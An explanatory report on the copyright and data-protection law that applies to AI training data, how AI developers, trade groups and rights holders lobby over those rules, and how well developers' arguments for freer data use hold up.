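# How AI developers have lobbied on copyright and data-protection rules for training data, and how earlier technology industries did it

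## What do copyright and data-protection law require of someone who trains an AI model?

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns from training data: text, images, sound, computer code and other records. Its developer gathers this data, often billions of items, largely from the web. Other people created most of it, and much of it describes other people, so both copyright and data-protection law apply to training. Copyright lets a work's author, or whoever has acquired the author's rights (the rights holder), control who may copy it. Data-protection law gives people some control over what organisations do with information about them. AI developers have lobbied governments over both, and so have rights holders.

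A local newspaper might publish a 600-word article online about a planning dispute that names one of the objectors, gives her age and street, and mentions that she has multiple sclerosis. Copyright protects the reporter's wording but not the facts, which any other journalist may repeat. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses news articles to illustrate this distinction. Data-protection law covers the facts about the objector, not the reporter's wording, because those facts are personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable person) whoever writes them down. A developer that buys a licence from the newspaper has therefore dealt with the copyright but may still have obligations to the objector under data-protection law.

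### From web page to model

To collect training data, a developer either downloads web pages with a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, or takes a ready-made collection of scraped pages such as Common Crawl. Either way, someone has made a copy, which is an act copyright reserves to the rights holder, and deleting the copy afterwards does not undo that. The U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that advises Congress on copyright, asked for public comments on AI training. Most commenters accepted, or at least did not dispute, that gathering a dataset involves the right of reproduction, according to the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025.

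Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the download also counts as processing personal data, a term that covers collecting, storing, altering and nearly anything else done with it. The developer needs a legal basis for this. Because the data came from a newspaper rather than from the woman, the developer must also inform her. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) traces this duty to Article 14. The GDPR exempts a company from the duty where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, interprets that exemption narrowly for web scraping in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

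Developers then store the article, usually in several places. They move files between machines, convert them to other formats and load the whole dataset onto fast storage before training, and each step makes another copy. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens governs it. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Storing the article also counts as processing the woman's personal data, and the GDPR allows a company to hold only as much personal data as its purpose needs.

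Developers then filter the data. They remove duplicates, harmful material and badly written text, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. A cleaned or compressed version can still be a copy if the reporter's expression survives in it. Abridging or rewriting the article may fall under the separate right to make adaptations, and dropping the byline may break a US rule against removing copyright information. Filtering is also the developer's best chance to protect the woman. The developer can replace names and email addresses with invented ones, or leave out sites on sensitive subjects, and the EDPB lists both among the measures that may count in a developer's favour.

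During training, the model predicts each next token of the article. Given "the council rejected the", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights (billions of internal numbers) to make the actual next token, "appeal", slightly more likely. This process makes working copies of the text in memory. Under US law, a copy counts only if it lasts for more than a transitory period, and an appeals court once treated 1.2 seconds in a buffer as too short, so whether these copies infringe may depend on how long the hardware holds them.

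It is harder to say whether the finished weights still contain the article. Google told the UK government that its models are "not databases or information retrieval systems". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, noted that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up about 80,000. That difference is good evidence that a model doesn't store everything, but models do memorise some items, especially ones that appear repeatedly in the data. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that if a model can reproduce a work closely without the user supplying the text, the work must be in the weights in some form, and copying the weights may then infringe copyright in that work. Courts have reached different conclusions on the evidence before them. A Munich court found that an OpenAI model contained memorised song lyrics, while an English court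 saw no proof that Stability AI's model contained Getty's pictures.

The EDPB takes a similar view of personal data, which it says can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to provide it. It says regulators should treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

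The last stage is output. If a user asks about the planning dispute and the chatbot prints two of the reporter's paragraphs, it has probably made an infringing copy. If it names the objector and her illness, it has processed her data again, and it may get her details wrong because it infers them statistically. Many chatbots also search the web when answering and feed the pages they find to the model (retrieval-augmented generation), which makes new copies separate from those made in training.

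### Exceptions and payment

Copying without permission is not always infringement. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which courts decide case by case on four statutory factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character. Developers say learning language patterns is a new purpose; news publishers say a chatbot that summarises the news has the same purpose as the news.
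2. The nature of the work. A planning report is closer to bare fact than a novel is, which helps the developer a little.
3. How much of the work the developer took, which in training is normally all of it.
4. The effect on the market for the work, including whether the use replaces the original.

A developer sued for copyright infringement has to prove fair use. The Copyright Office thinks training and retrieval need separate analysis, so a developer can win on one and lose on the other.

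Other countries have specific copyright exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the analysis of large numbers of works by computer. The EU has two. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, even if rights holders object. The other lets everyone else mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online works requires a machine-readable signal. How far either exception covers AI training is still partly unsettled.

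Singapore and Japan have no formal opt-out. Under Japan's official guidance, however, the exception does not cover material behind technical barriers, and the UK government counts robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website, among those barriers. In practice, this brings Japan closer to an opt-out system than its reputation suggests. International treaties also limit the exceptions any country can enact. An exception must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. Some authors' societies argue that an exception for AI training fails this test.

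Where no exception applies, the developer needs a licence, which the law allows in three forms. Under a voluntary licence, the newspaper can set its price or refuse. Under a compulsory licence, the law sets the rate and the newspaper cannot refuse. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society that represents many publishers negotiates a price, and its licence covers every publisher of that kind, including non-members, except those that opt out.

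One of the main factual disputes behind the lobbying is whether voluntary licences can work at the scale of the web. The venture capital firm a16z told the U.S. Copyright Office that any meaningful payment to individual rights holders would cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". Getty Images, the picture agency, replied that licences for large training collections are already on sale, and both companies have money at stake. Some music and image models are trained entirely on licensed work, which supports Getty's position in those sectors. They are much weaker evidence for forum posts and product reviews, whose owners, as Meta pointed out, nobody could find.

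Compulsory licensing has little support. Rights holders would lose the power to refuse, and technology firms would have to pay for something they consider free. The Office wants it only where a market cannot function, partly because such licences are hard to abolish once an industry is used to them. In India, however, a government working paper of December 2025 proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Extended collective licensing drew somewhat more support in the United States, mostly for particular kinds of work such as visual art.

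### The person in the article

The GDPR requires a company to have one of the legal bases it lists for processing personal data. Consent is hardly practical for scraped data, because the developer would have to reach everyone mentioned on the pages, rather than get a single licence from a newspaper. Developers therefore rely on "legitimate interests", which allows processing without consent if it passes a three-part test. The EDPB has set out how regulators should apply the test to AI.

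The developer must first have a legitimate interest, one that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This part is easy, since building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. The processing must also be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work. The developer therefore has to explain why the model needs the woman's name when it could learn the same grammar from "a local resident". Finally, her interests and rights must not override the developer's. This depends largely on what she could reasonably expect. She has never dealt with the developer and may not know that the article is online, and a sentence in the developer's privacy policy is not enough to show that she could expect this use. The developer can improve its position by letting people opt out before training starts, by waiting a while between collection and use, or by obeying robots.txt. Even if the developer meets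 all three conditions, she keeps a right to object.

Nobody can predict the outcome of this balance, and the EDPB insists on judging each case separately. This uncertainty is one of developers' main complaints.

Her illness is subject to stricter rules. Health is special-category data, like religion and sexuality, and the GDPR forbids processing it unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that people have plainly made public themselves, but in this example the newspaper published the diagnosis. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about Meta, that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Taken literally, the ruling could make almost any general crawl of the web unlawful. The EDPB repeated it in 2024 without working out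 what it means for AI models.

Suppose the woman now asks the developer to erase her data. It can easily delete the article from its stored dataset, but the trained model has no entry under her name to delete. Training on the article slightly changed a great many weights, and millions of other documents changed the same weights. Retraining without the article would remove its influence but would be very expensive. Cheaper methods include filters that block her name in the output and "unlearning" techniques that try to suppress what the model has absorbed. The EDPB accepts these as mitigating measures, which falls short of treating them as erasure. A filter also helps only while the developer controls the model. The U.S. Copyright Office reported in 2025 that users had downloaded the weights of one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month, according to figures from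 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models for download.

Some of these rules may change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, where member states' governments meet, agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR, which it announced in its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new article would explicitly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text. The position would also allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The amendments are not law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

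### Four things a developer may want

Developers' requests to governments fall into four kinds.

- A new exception would permit something that the law now forbids. Many AI developers asked the UK government for exceptions to copyright on the ground that these would support innovation.
- Confirmation that existing law already permits training would give official backing to a reading that developers already rely on. In its comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, a16z called training "a use that falls squarely within the protections of the fair use doctrine".
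- Removal of a disclosure duty would repeal or narrow a rule that makes developers reveal what they trained on. The EU and some US states have such rules.
- No new rule means leaving the law as it is when somebody proposes a fresh obligation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, saw "no principled basis" for a compulsory licence.

One submission can contain several of these requests. The a16z sentence above was part of an argument against compulsory licensing, so it also belongs under "no new rule". Rights holders make some of the same requests. In the UK, many of them wanted copyright law left unchanged because it already requires permission.

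The distinction between creating a new exception and confirming existing law is the most open to dispute. A developer that believes training is already lawful will call a new statute a clarification, while a newspaper that disagrees will call it a taking. The answer depends on whether the copying would be lawful without the new statute, which no court has finally decided in several countries. The EU's proposed article on legitimate interests is an example. KIberblick notes that developers often rely on that basis today, although its use for training has been legally contested.

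How much a developer gains from opposing new rules also depends on the country, because under existing law developers can argue fair use in the United States but have to get permission in the United Kingdom. The default copyright rules below follow the UK government's survey of March 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Default copyright rule for training |
| --- | --- |
| United States | No specific exception; courts decide case by case whether training is fair use |
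| European Union | TDM allowed on lawfully accessed works unless the rights holder opts out; no opt-out from scientific research |
| United Kingdom | Permission needed, apart from narrow exceptions such as non-commercial research |
| Australia | No TDM exception |
| Japan | Allowed unless the purpose is to enjoy the work's expression or the use unreasonably harms rights holders |
| Singapore | Allowed for computational analysis, commercial or not, with lawful access |

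## Who lobbies on training data, and how can anyone tell whether it works?

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all lobby in Washington, but copyright matters more to some than to others. OpenAI, Meta and Google each reported lobbying on it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic concentrated on defence procurement, export controls and energy. Investors lobby too, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

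Companies also lobby through trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. OpenAI is a partner of Chamber of Progress and a member of TechNet, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Associations often state their position more openly than their members do. CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urged the US government to oppose any measure that would "narrow fair use or impose de facto licensing requirements". It also called on federal agencies to affirm that training can be lawful, and on US trade negotiators to press other countries for text and data mining exceptions.

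On the rights holders' side, the Copyright Alliance represents many kinds of creators and publishers. Its head argues for paid licences in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026). The News/Media Alliance represents newspapers and magazines, and the Authors Guild represents writers. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the Motion Picture Association lobby for the record labels and film studios. Academic publishers are newer to this lobbying in Washington, where their international association hired a lobbying firm in late 2025, partly because of AI. Some rights holders also do business with developers. OpenAI cites its contract with the Associated Press, for example, when it argues against new copyright duties.

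Some groups side with developers on fair use for their own reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed an amicus brief in the *In re OpenAI* litigation on 30 October 2026. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, its lawyers McSherry and Noble (2026) presented the brief as a defence of the public, including researchers and people with disabilities, who also rely on fair use. Research libraries want to keep fair use broad because they depend on it for their digital collections. Some copyright scholars, such as Matthew Sag of Emory University, defend training by arguing that copyright protects expression and a model mostly learns facts and patterns. The EFF and the library associations took Google's side over book scanning years before ChatGPT existed, so their position is hard to attribute to funding from AI companies.

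### What each side spends

The most detailed figures are American, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. The developers' figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Universal's total comes from Legis1, which summarises filings, and the Recording Academy's comes from Legis1 (2026). The RIAA and film association figures are a year older and come from Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).

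| Organisation | Quarter | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | April–June 2026 | $5.99 million |
| Google | April–June 2026 | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| Universal Music Group | April–June 2026 | $660,000 |
| Recording Academy | April–June 2026 | $120,778 |
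| RIAA | April–June 2025 | $1.9 million |
| Motion Picture Association | April–June 2025 | $690,000 |

The five developers' totals add up to about $15.4 million, more than four times the total for the music and film bodies in the table. But Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety and energy, while the RIAA works mostly on copyright and related trade questions. OpenAI's lobbying budget for the quarter, across all issues, was smaller than the RIAA's a year earlier, so the record labels may well outspend OpenAI on copyright. The songwriters' society ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more in 2025 than Anthropic or Apple did, according to Bloomberg Government.

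Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times story. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology firm.

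Published lobbying totals depend heavily on who compiles them. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) put the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $5.1 million at most. POGO may have added the fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which would count some money twice because a company's own total should already include them.

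Broader counts are even less useful for measuring lobbying on training data. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but its search terms included "robotics" and "self-driving", and it counted the full fee even when a filing also covered other subjects. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts more than 3,500 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, but includes anyone whose filings mentioned data centres or autonomous vehicles. Part of the growth in AI lobbying is relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that if you used to lobby on technology, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

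Figures for Brussels are less precise. Companies in the EU Transparency Register report their lobbying costs once a year, as a range, and do not split them by subject. Unlike the US Congress, however, the European Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists.

AI developers, executives and investors have put more money into elections than any of these companies spends on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts their election spending at more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that hide their donors. The Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on such spending, counted money from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's camps. Eleven large technology firms and their main associations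 spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

The donors disagree with each other, mainly about safety regulation. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, and Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, attacked him. Bores lost. Nobody can tell from such a race whether either company's money helped its position on copyright.

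### Reading a disclosure form

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 20 January 2026, covers the last three months of 2025 and gives a single total of $890,000 for lobbying. The form has a separate page for each general subject the filer picks from a set list, and OpenAI picked the computer industry, copyright and science. On the copyright page, it gave the specific issues as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", named two lobbyists and said they had contacted the Senate and the House of Representatives.

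OpenAI named no bill and stated no position. The law does not require companies to divide their spending by subject, and OpenAI did not, so copyright could account for most of the $890,000 or hardly any. It is also unclear whether OpenAI discussed copyright with the White House. The company listed the White House on its computer-industry page but not on its copyright page, though the computer-industry page does mention copyright, beside cloud computing and cybersecurity. It mentioned privacy only on the science page, without detail.

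A longer form can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 uses seven subject codes and cites twelve bills by number. It names neither copyright nor privacy, but one entry, "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover a copyright bill. The absence of copyright from the form is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic did not lobby on it.

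Filers can choose to state a position. According to Legis1 (2026), Sony Music reported support for several bills in the same quarter, including the TRAIN Act, which would help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their works. Lobbyists must also list recent government jobs. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists one lobbyist who was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and another who was deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026.

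Federal forms also omit other spending. Companies can pay a firm for strategic advice without registering it as their lobbyist, and Bloomberg Government found an AI defence company doing this with a large Washington firm. State lobbying falls under separate state rules. The Revolving Door Project used the ranges that Texas publishes to calculate that OpenAI spent between about $0.9 million and $1.7 million on lobbying there in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI may therefore have spent as much in one state as it did on a full quarter of federal lobbying. Some organisations mistakenly include state lobbying in their federal totals, according to ProPublica. Federal filers also round to the nearest $10,000 and can leave out very small sums.

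Developers' positions are easier to find in hearings and public submissions than in federal lobbying forms. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

### From effort to influence

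Spending figures measure effort. To show influence, a researcher has to give some reason to think the rule would have been different without the lobbying.

One method is to search later amendments or laws for runs of words from a company's submission, as campaigners did with amendments to the GDPR. A long match shows where the wording came from, but the legislator may have copied it because they already agreed with it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021) extended this approach to comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Charities that had recently received money from a company's foundation submitted comments more similar to the company's than other charities did. When those charities had commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was also more similar to the company's comments. The study shows why it matters who funds a group that looks independent,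 but it covers many industries and proves nothing about any particular group in the AI debate.

Text matching can miss successful lobbying on training data, because developers often want a government to leave the law unchanged. If a bill dies in committee, there is no final text to compare with anyone's submission.

Meeting logs show who met officials and when, but usually give only the general topic. Internal documents can supply the details, as officials' briefing notes have in Australia. They are harder to get in the United States, where the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress or the president's immediate staff. In its January filing, OpenAI listed five bodies it had contacted: the Senate, the House, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Labor departments. Only the two departments are subject to the Act, and OpenAI did not mention copyright on the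 page where it listed them.

It is easy to show that a policy followed lobbying, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the lobbying caused it. OpenAI wrote to the Trump administration in support of having federal law override state AI laws, known as preemption, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws. The letter may have helped, but the administration was already close to technology investors and hostile to AI regulation, so it might have issued the order anyway.

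Lobbyists' own claims of success need the same caution. Mitch Glazier, who heads the RIAA, told Bloomberg Government that there had been "a grand evolution within the administration" on its issues between May and December 2025. His members pay for results, so he has a reason to report progress. According to CCIA, the White House took the view in its March 2026 legislative framework that training on copyrighted works does not inherently break the law, while acknowledging that courts were deciding fair use case by case. The record labels could count that as a success only because the framework did not propose a new exception. Developers claim credit too. The Revolving Door Project notes that OpenAI took credit for the close match between New York's AI safety law and California's.

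### Does money predict the result?

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided hand-picking cases by drawing a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue, measured each side's resources and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. The richer side was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. Defending existing policy was a much bigger advantage, and on about 60% of the issues nothing changed.

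Money may still influence policy. On many of the issues, each side had both rich and poor allies, so the two sides' resources partly cancelled out. Existing policy also reflects earlier contests, which wealthy interests may already have won. The study predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which opened the way to much of today's election spending.

The status quo on training data helps developers in the United States and rights holders in the United Kingdom. Counting each failed bill in Washington as a win for OpenAI, and each failed copyright exception in London as a win for publishers, would mostly measure how rarely legislatures act.

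Lobbying can also be profitable when its effect is too small to detect. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated that spending barely changed the probability that a policy would pass, but that the average return was still over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies. The sums at stake in training data are also large. Suppose a bill would make developers pay rights holders $10 billion a year, roughly the bottom of a16z's range. At their second-quarter rate, the five developers in the table spend about $62 million a year on lobbying of all kinds. That spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a bill by about 0.6 percentage points, which no study of a single issue could detect.

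There is less research on AI lobbying itself. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which industry influence bends policy away from the public interest. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems governments take up. Thirteen named advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of the information policymakers receive. Seven named companies' status among officials, and seven named influence over the media. These are informed people's impressions, and the study did not test whether any policy changed as a result. If the experts are right, lobbying registers miss most of the important channels, because advocacy is the only one companies routinely have to report.

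## What reasons do developers give for freer use of data, and how well do they hold up?

Politicians who side with AI developers on training data tend to repeat the developers' reasons. In mid-2025 President Trump said it was "not doable" for a successful AI programme to pay for every article and book it learns from, and compared training to a person reading. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) quotes the remark and notes that people who share this view also say the United States needs the data to beat China. Developers and their allies also warn that licence fees would shut out small firms and that strict rules would drive investment abroad. Several of these arguments depend on the cost of licensing a whole training set, which nobody knows.

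### Training as learning

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that training on books is fair use. OpenAI (2026) compares a model to a student who takes a practice exam, marks it with an answer key and does better next time. The practice exam is the training text, and the real exam is text kept out of training. OpenAI judges its models mainly on the real exam, so a model that had only memorised its training text would do badly. OpenAI argues that a model takes grammar, facts and common phrases from a book, none of which copyright protects. *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's parallel motion against news publishers, relies on the same principle, that "Nobody owns facts".

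The evidence on output mostly supports OpenAI, because ChatGPT reproduces too little text to replace reading a novel. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 passages from the 212 books in the authors' case, 12 of them 32 words or shorter. A similar search found 24 passages from the publishers' articles, and the publishers' own experts found comparably low rates.

The claim that a model holds only patterns is weaker. OpenAI concedes that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a common idiom from a passage that recurs because the book is popular. A memorised page is also a statistical pattern. The authors' expert extracted 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones* from a model, although he needed 5.3 million prompts to produce his results and the passage also appears in Amazon's free sample. Experts for three of the publisher groups used more than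 250 million prompts and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. OpenAI presents that share as tiny, but the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, and 2% of that would be more than 200,000 articles.

OpenAI's comparison of the model to a student conflicts with its claim, in the same motion, that pretraining is "fundamentally different from reading a book". OpenAI uses the comparison to make training look innocent, but it needs training to differ from reading to argue that the use is transformative. Students also usually buy or borrow their books, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs have asked the court to rule that OpenAI infringed by pirating the books as well as by training on them.

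Judges also disagree about whether the scale of a model's output matters. According to PPC Land (2026), the publishers calculate from OpenAI's list prices that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800. William Alsup, the judge in a case against Anthropic, thought that competition from a model's output was no different from the competition that follows when schools teach children to write well. Vince Chhabria, who heard a similar case against Meta, thought it was very different, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. Copyright has never protected authors from new writers as such, so the question is whether enough cheap competition becomes a different kind of harm.

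A court could accept the learning argument and still limit what chatbots do after training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the New York court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). By early November, Judge Sidney Stein had admitted 56 amicus briefs and had not yet ruled (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

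### Is licensing at this scale impossible?

OpenAI says its models train on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens, and that the cost of negotiating over individual works would "vastly exceed the marginal benefit of those works". A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a developer spent $1 billion on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens and divided the money among the works by length. A 100,000-word novel, at about 130,000 tokens, would earn $13 and a 600-word newspaper article about 8 cents, less than it would cost to draft a contract for either.

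But developers can license whole archives from publishers and platforms instead of one article at a time. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), which runs to June, includes 48 deals for news, 16 for music and audio and 12 for images and video.

Most prices are secret, and the ones below come mainly from press reports. The sources are PYMNTS's *Amazon to Pay NYT Up to $25 Million for AI Licensing*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, and the dataset *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*.

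| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million across five years |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year |
| Shutterstock | Apple | $50 million |
| Shutterstock | Amazon | $25–50 million |
| Yelp | Perplexity and others | $47 million |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | $25–30 million across three years |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
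| Wiley | Undisclosed | $23 million |

These prices reflect more than the right to train. News Corp takes part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's technology, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. Amazon's contract with The New York Times covers training, as Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reported, but it also pays for current journalism. Buyers increasingly want live access to new material. Media and the Machine counts two deals for live access or attribution in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. Some buyers are probably also paying to avoid a lawsuit.

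The UK government's March 2026 impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, found that most reported licensing deals were between large rights holders and large developers and mainly covered paywalled or private material. It was often unclear whether freelancers received anything. Reddit's contract shows that a platform can license millions of users' posts at once, which weakens the claim that forum text cannot be licensed, but a personal blog has no such intermediary. Collective deals may help smaller publishers. According to Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, the News/Media Alliance agreed one with Bria, a developer of image models, in March 2026 on behalf of 2,200 members.

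Licensing is clearly possible for archives with an identifiable owner, but still unproven for the rest of the web. Developers sometimes fail to distinguish between the two. The UK government cites their statement that nobody could build the current leading models without copyrighted work. This is very likely true, but it doesn't establish whether developers could pay for that work. Even the US Justice Department, which supports OpenAI in court, "takes no position" on whether a licensing system would be feasible. The US Copyright Office was more optimistic. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it saw voluntary markets developing and suggested collective approaches where gaps persist.

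### What the bill might be

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Multiplying that rate by the 10.8 million works that news publishers assert against OpenAI gives $32.4 billion, which is a bad estimate of what training data costs.

- The Anthropic settlement priced claims over pirated copies. It compensated authors for past conduct and did not set a fee for training.
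- The 10.8 million works are news articles, and a short report on snowfall is not worth as much as a book. The authors' case against OpenAI names 212 books, which at $3,000 each come to $636,000, although the authors want to represent a much larger class.
- The publishers' own experts say that OpenAI used only 6.3 million of the articles in training, by OpenAI's account. That alone cuts the total to $18.9 billion.
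- The two sides disagree about how to count. The publishers want damages for each article, while counting by newspaper issue would shrink the number of works enormously.

Amazon's contract gives a much lower figure. The *New York Times* is suing over 6.03 million articles. If Amazon's $20–25 million a year covered all of them, it would be paying about $3.30 to $4.15 per article per year, and 10.8 million articles at the same rate would cost roughly $36–45 million a year. This estimate is also crude, because the contract may not cover the whole archive and Amazon negotiated while the law was unsettled, which probably lowered the price. Still, the settlement-based figure is at least 700 times a year's fees at this rate. Estimates of licensing costs should therefore state whether they are based on a settlement or a negotiated contract.

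### Would only the richest firms be able to train?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, and that most of the money would go to old media companies with big archives. The EFF, a digital-rights non-profit, shares the worry about competition. It warns that private licences "will entrench the best-funded and earliest-arriving companies" at the expense of small developers, researchers and non-profits. The UK government notes that large firms that control social media platforms have a further advantage, because their terms of service let them train on users' posts. Stricter copyright would make that advantage more valuable.

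However, data costs frontier developers far less than staff, hardware and energy. The UK government puts the global market for training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of the £197 billion in total AI investment in 2024. A start-up that cannot afford the data for a frontier model probably cannot afford the chips either.

But that 1% reflects what developers pay while they take most web text for free. If they had to license everything, the share would depend on the price. Ten billion dollars a year, roughly the bottom of a16z's range, would be about 4% of the 2024 investment figure, and a hundred billion would be about 40%. Fees would keep out all but a few companies at the higher price, but would be a minor expense for a well-funded start-up at prices close to Amazon's.

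A developer that pays for licences with a share of its revenue owes little until it sells something. Bria's deal with the News/Media Alliance, for example, splits revenue equally, according to Everything-PR. Relying on fair use also costs money, because the developer has to defend itself against any lawsuit, and the EFF expects some companies to settle or buy licences simply because going to court is risky. If the aim is to protect competition, a clear copyright exception would help small developers more than the present US position does.

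### China

In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that treating training as fair use was essential to keeping America's lead over China, according to Jacobs in *Trump administration's "AI Action Plan" may redefine fair use*. The best version of the argument is that Chinese developers will copy American books and articles whatever an American court decides, so if only American developers have to pay, authors will still not control the use of their work and the United States may lose its lead.

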